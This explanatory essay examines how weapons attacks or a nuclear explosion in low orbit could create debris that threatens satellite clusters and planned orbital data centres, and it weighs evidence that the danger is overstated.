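The satellites in Google's Suncatcher cluster all travel in almost the same direction, so they move past each other at roughly walking pace. Fortune compared the cluster to 81 cars racing round a speedway at 17,500 miles per hour, with just enough room between them to brake safely on a motorway, which is misleading about their relative speed.

Debris from outside is a bigger problem. Forecasts of where a fragment will pass often have errors of hundreds of metres, more than the distance between neighbouring satellites. A warning for one satellite would therefore often apply to several, and if one moved sideways, it might get in a neighbour's way. Google would probably have to move the whole cluster together, then restore the formation before the laser links worked properly again.

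If a missile shattered one satellite, fragments moving at 100 metres per second would reach a neighbour 150 metres away in a second and a half, too soon for it to dodge. But these fragments would be far slower than debris from another orbit. At 100 metres per second, a fragment would have to weigh eight times as much as the neighbour to shatter it. The fragments would therefore probably disable nearby satellites but leave them mostly whole.

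The risk to other spacecraft depends heavily on how many of the satellites shatter. If all 81 weighed two tonnes and shattered, they would produce about 124,000 pieces over 10 cm, four times the number of tracked objects in low orbit today. If one shattered and the other 80 stopped working, there would be about 1,500 such pieces and 80 large objects that nobody could steer. The intact satellites might come down within a few years, but until then, debris from outside the group could hit them at full speed and shatter them too.

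### The collisions after a nuclear explosion

A nuclear explosion in low orbit is a useful test of the warning about debris because it could disable almost every satellite there. *Effects of a Nuclear Detonation in Low Earth Orbit* (Petersen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) models a one-megaton explosion 500 km above the South Atlantic. In its central case, radiation disables about 98% of some 13,300 satellites within a week, leaving them unable to avoid each other.

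Petersen and colleagues expect about 19 collisions in the first year, compared with about one without the explosion. Over ten years, they expect 26 instead of 12. Most of the extra collisions come early because drag later removes many of the dead satellites, leaving about 5,600 in low orbit after one year and 2,100 after ten.

Even with almost every satellite out of control, collisions would become less frequent after the first year, which is far from an immediate chain reaction. But about 3,900 new fragments over 10 cm would still be in orbit after a decade, along with 6,200 older pieces of debris, and those at higher altitudes would stay in orbit much longer.

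The model probably underestimates the danger by leaving out collisions with debris smaller than 10 cm. It may also overestimate it, because it predicts 12 collisions in a decade without an explosion, which is more than the historical record would suggest, though there are also far more satellites now. Radiation, not debris, would be the main reason low orbit was unusable at first. Trapped electrons could disable a replacement satellite launched soon after the explosion before any fragment hit it.

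### What "unusable" could mean

In the mildest case, an attack would only make orbit more expensive to use. Operators would spend more on tracking, fuel and insurance, and their satellites would spend more time out of position. Congestion raises costs even without major collisions, according to a World Economic Forum report described in Advanced Television's *Orbital debris a real danger* (2026). According to The Space Review, later users would pay these costs too, including poorer countries that have few satellites so far.

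A worse outcome would be the loss of one band of altitudes. Suppose a missile shatters a two-tonne satellite at 850 km, and the 79,000 pieces over 1 cm spread evenly through a band 200 km deep. A satellite in that band might have 10 square metres of vital parts and otherwise only panels that can survive a few holes. Its yearly risk of a fatal hit from the new debris, λ, would be about 0.2%. If it was built to last five years, its average life would be

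(1 − e^(−5λ)) / λ

or almost exactly five years. One missile would therefore barely affect the economics of the band.

If 100 satellites shattered, the yearly loss rate per satellite, λ, would be about 0.19, and the average life would fall to 3.2 years. Each year of service would then cost about 55% more, which a company might accept. If 1,000 shattered, the average life would fall to around six months, and each year of service would cost more than nine times as much. Few commercial operators would stay in the band, even though satellites could still fly there.

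At $10 million a missile and an 80% hit rate, destroying 1,000 satellites would take 1,250 missiles and cost $12.5 billion. An attacker might need fewer missiles, because the calculation leaves out collisions caused by the first fragments and damage from pieces smaller than 1 cm. But hitting one or a few orbital data centre satellites would not normally close a band.

The same attack at 550 km would have a similar effect at first, but the debris would clear much sooner. Light fragments would fall in about six months and most compact ones in about five years. Even a one-year gap in service would be serious for governments and companies that rely on weather forecasts and satellite internet.

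At the most extreme, "unusable" means that a runaway cascade of collisions has closed most of low orbit. The evidence does not suggest that an attack on orbital data centres would cause this quickly. ESA describes a possible cascade that would take centuries, and Petersen and colleagues find no cascade in the decade after a nuclear explosion. Thiele and colleagues compare a major collision to the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, which did lasting harm to a region but did not end shipping.

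If an attacker destroyed hundreds of satellites in a particular band above about 700 km, the debris could make that band unusable. It would be an exaggeration to say that a single strike could do this, or that debris could make the whole of low orbit unusable.

### The case that the danger is overstated

One argument against even this limited warning is that atmospheric drag clears debris from low orbits, where most satellites now fly. Much of the debris from Russia's 2021 test has already burned up. SpaceX can already use Starmind's lowest bands, where debris would come down in years rather than centuries.

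That is a good argument for flying low, but drag works slowly when solar activity is low, and a war could add fragments faster than drag removes them. Some fragments from a low orbit would also climb higher for a while, as they did after India's test. Google's design is for 650 km, where compact pieces could stay in orbit for a generation.

Satellites can dodge tracked objects very effectively, as Starlink's hundreds of thousands of manoeuvres show, but they can't dodge fragments that nobody can track. *Simulating the Evolution of Lethal Non-Trackable Population* (2024) treats these fragments separately for that reason, and *Report on Mega-Constellations to the Government of Canada* (2021) also warns that satellites cannot avoid them.

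Dodging also requires good information. SpaceX sees other operators' failure to share their satellites' planned positions as the main collision hazard, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Identifies Unshared Ephemeris Data as Primary Orbital Collision Hazard* (2026). Countries at war would be even less willing to share these positions. Tracking can also get worse quickly. During a solar storm in May 2024, nearly half of all working satellites in low orbit manoeuvred within three days to hold their height, and the changing drag made their paths hard to predict. Prediction errors in such conditions can reach several kilometres.

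The record since 2007 is probably the best evidence for the sceptics. China's anti-satellite test that year left thousands of fragments in one of the worst possible orbits, yet operators have kept flying satellites, and the number in orbit has grown enormously. In 2024, break-ups added more than 3,000 catalogued fragments, mostly because of faults in propulsion systems. Few people outside the industry noticed, although this was about as many fragments as the Chinese test left.

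But the Chinese test destroyed one satellite when there were few others to hit. Thiele and Boley estimated that after a test like India's, in a low orbit with 65,000 satellites, there would be a more than 25% chance of a fragment of at least 1 cm hitting one of them. They assumed that each satellite had an area of 10 square metres. Orbital data centres would be much larger, and at 100 square metres the same calculation gives about 94%. Introl's *The Orbital Data Center Race* (2026) reports that Starcloud alone has proposed 88,000 satellites.

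By ESA's measure, 96% of the long-term danger today comes from dead satellites and old rocket stages rather than working satellites, and it is most concentrated at an altitude of around 850 km. This supports the sceptics as long as the new satellites keep working and come down on time, but an attack could leave thousands of working satellites uncontrolled.

SpaceX could avoid most of the lasting danger by keeping Starmind below 600 km. But putting all one million satellites there would crowd them so tightly that a loss of control would soon lead to collisions. Spreading them through the higher bands would make collisions less frequent, but the fragments could stay in orbit for centuries.
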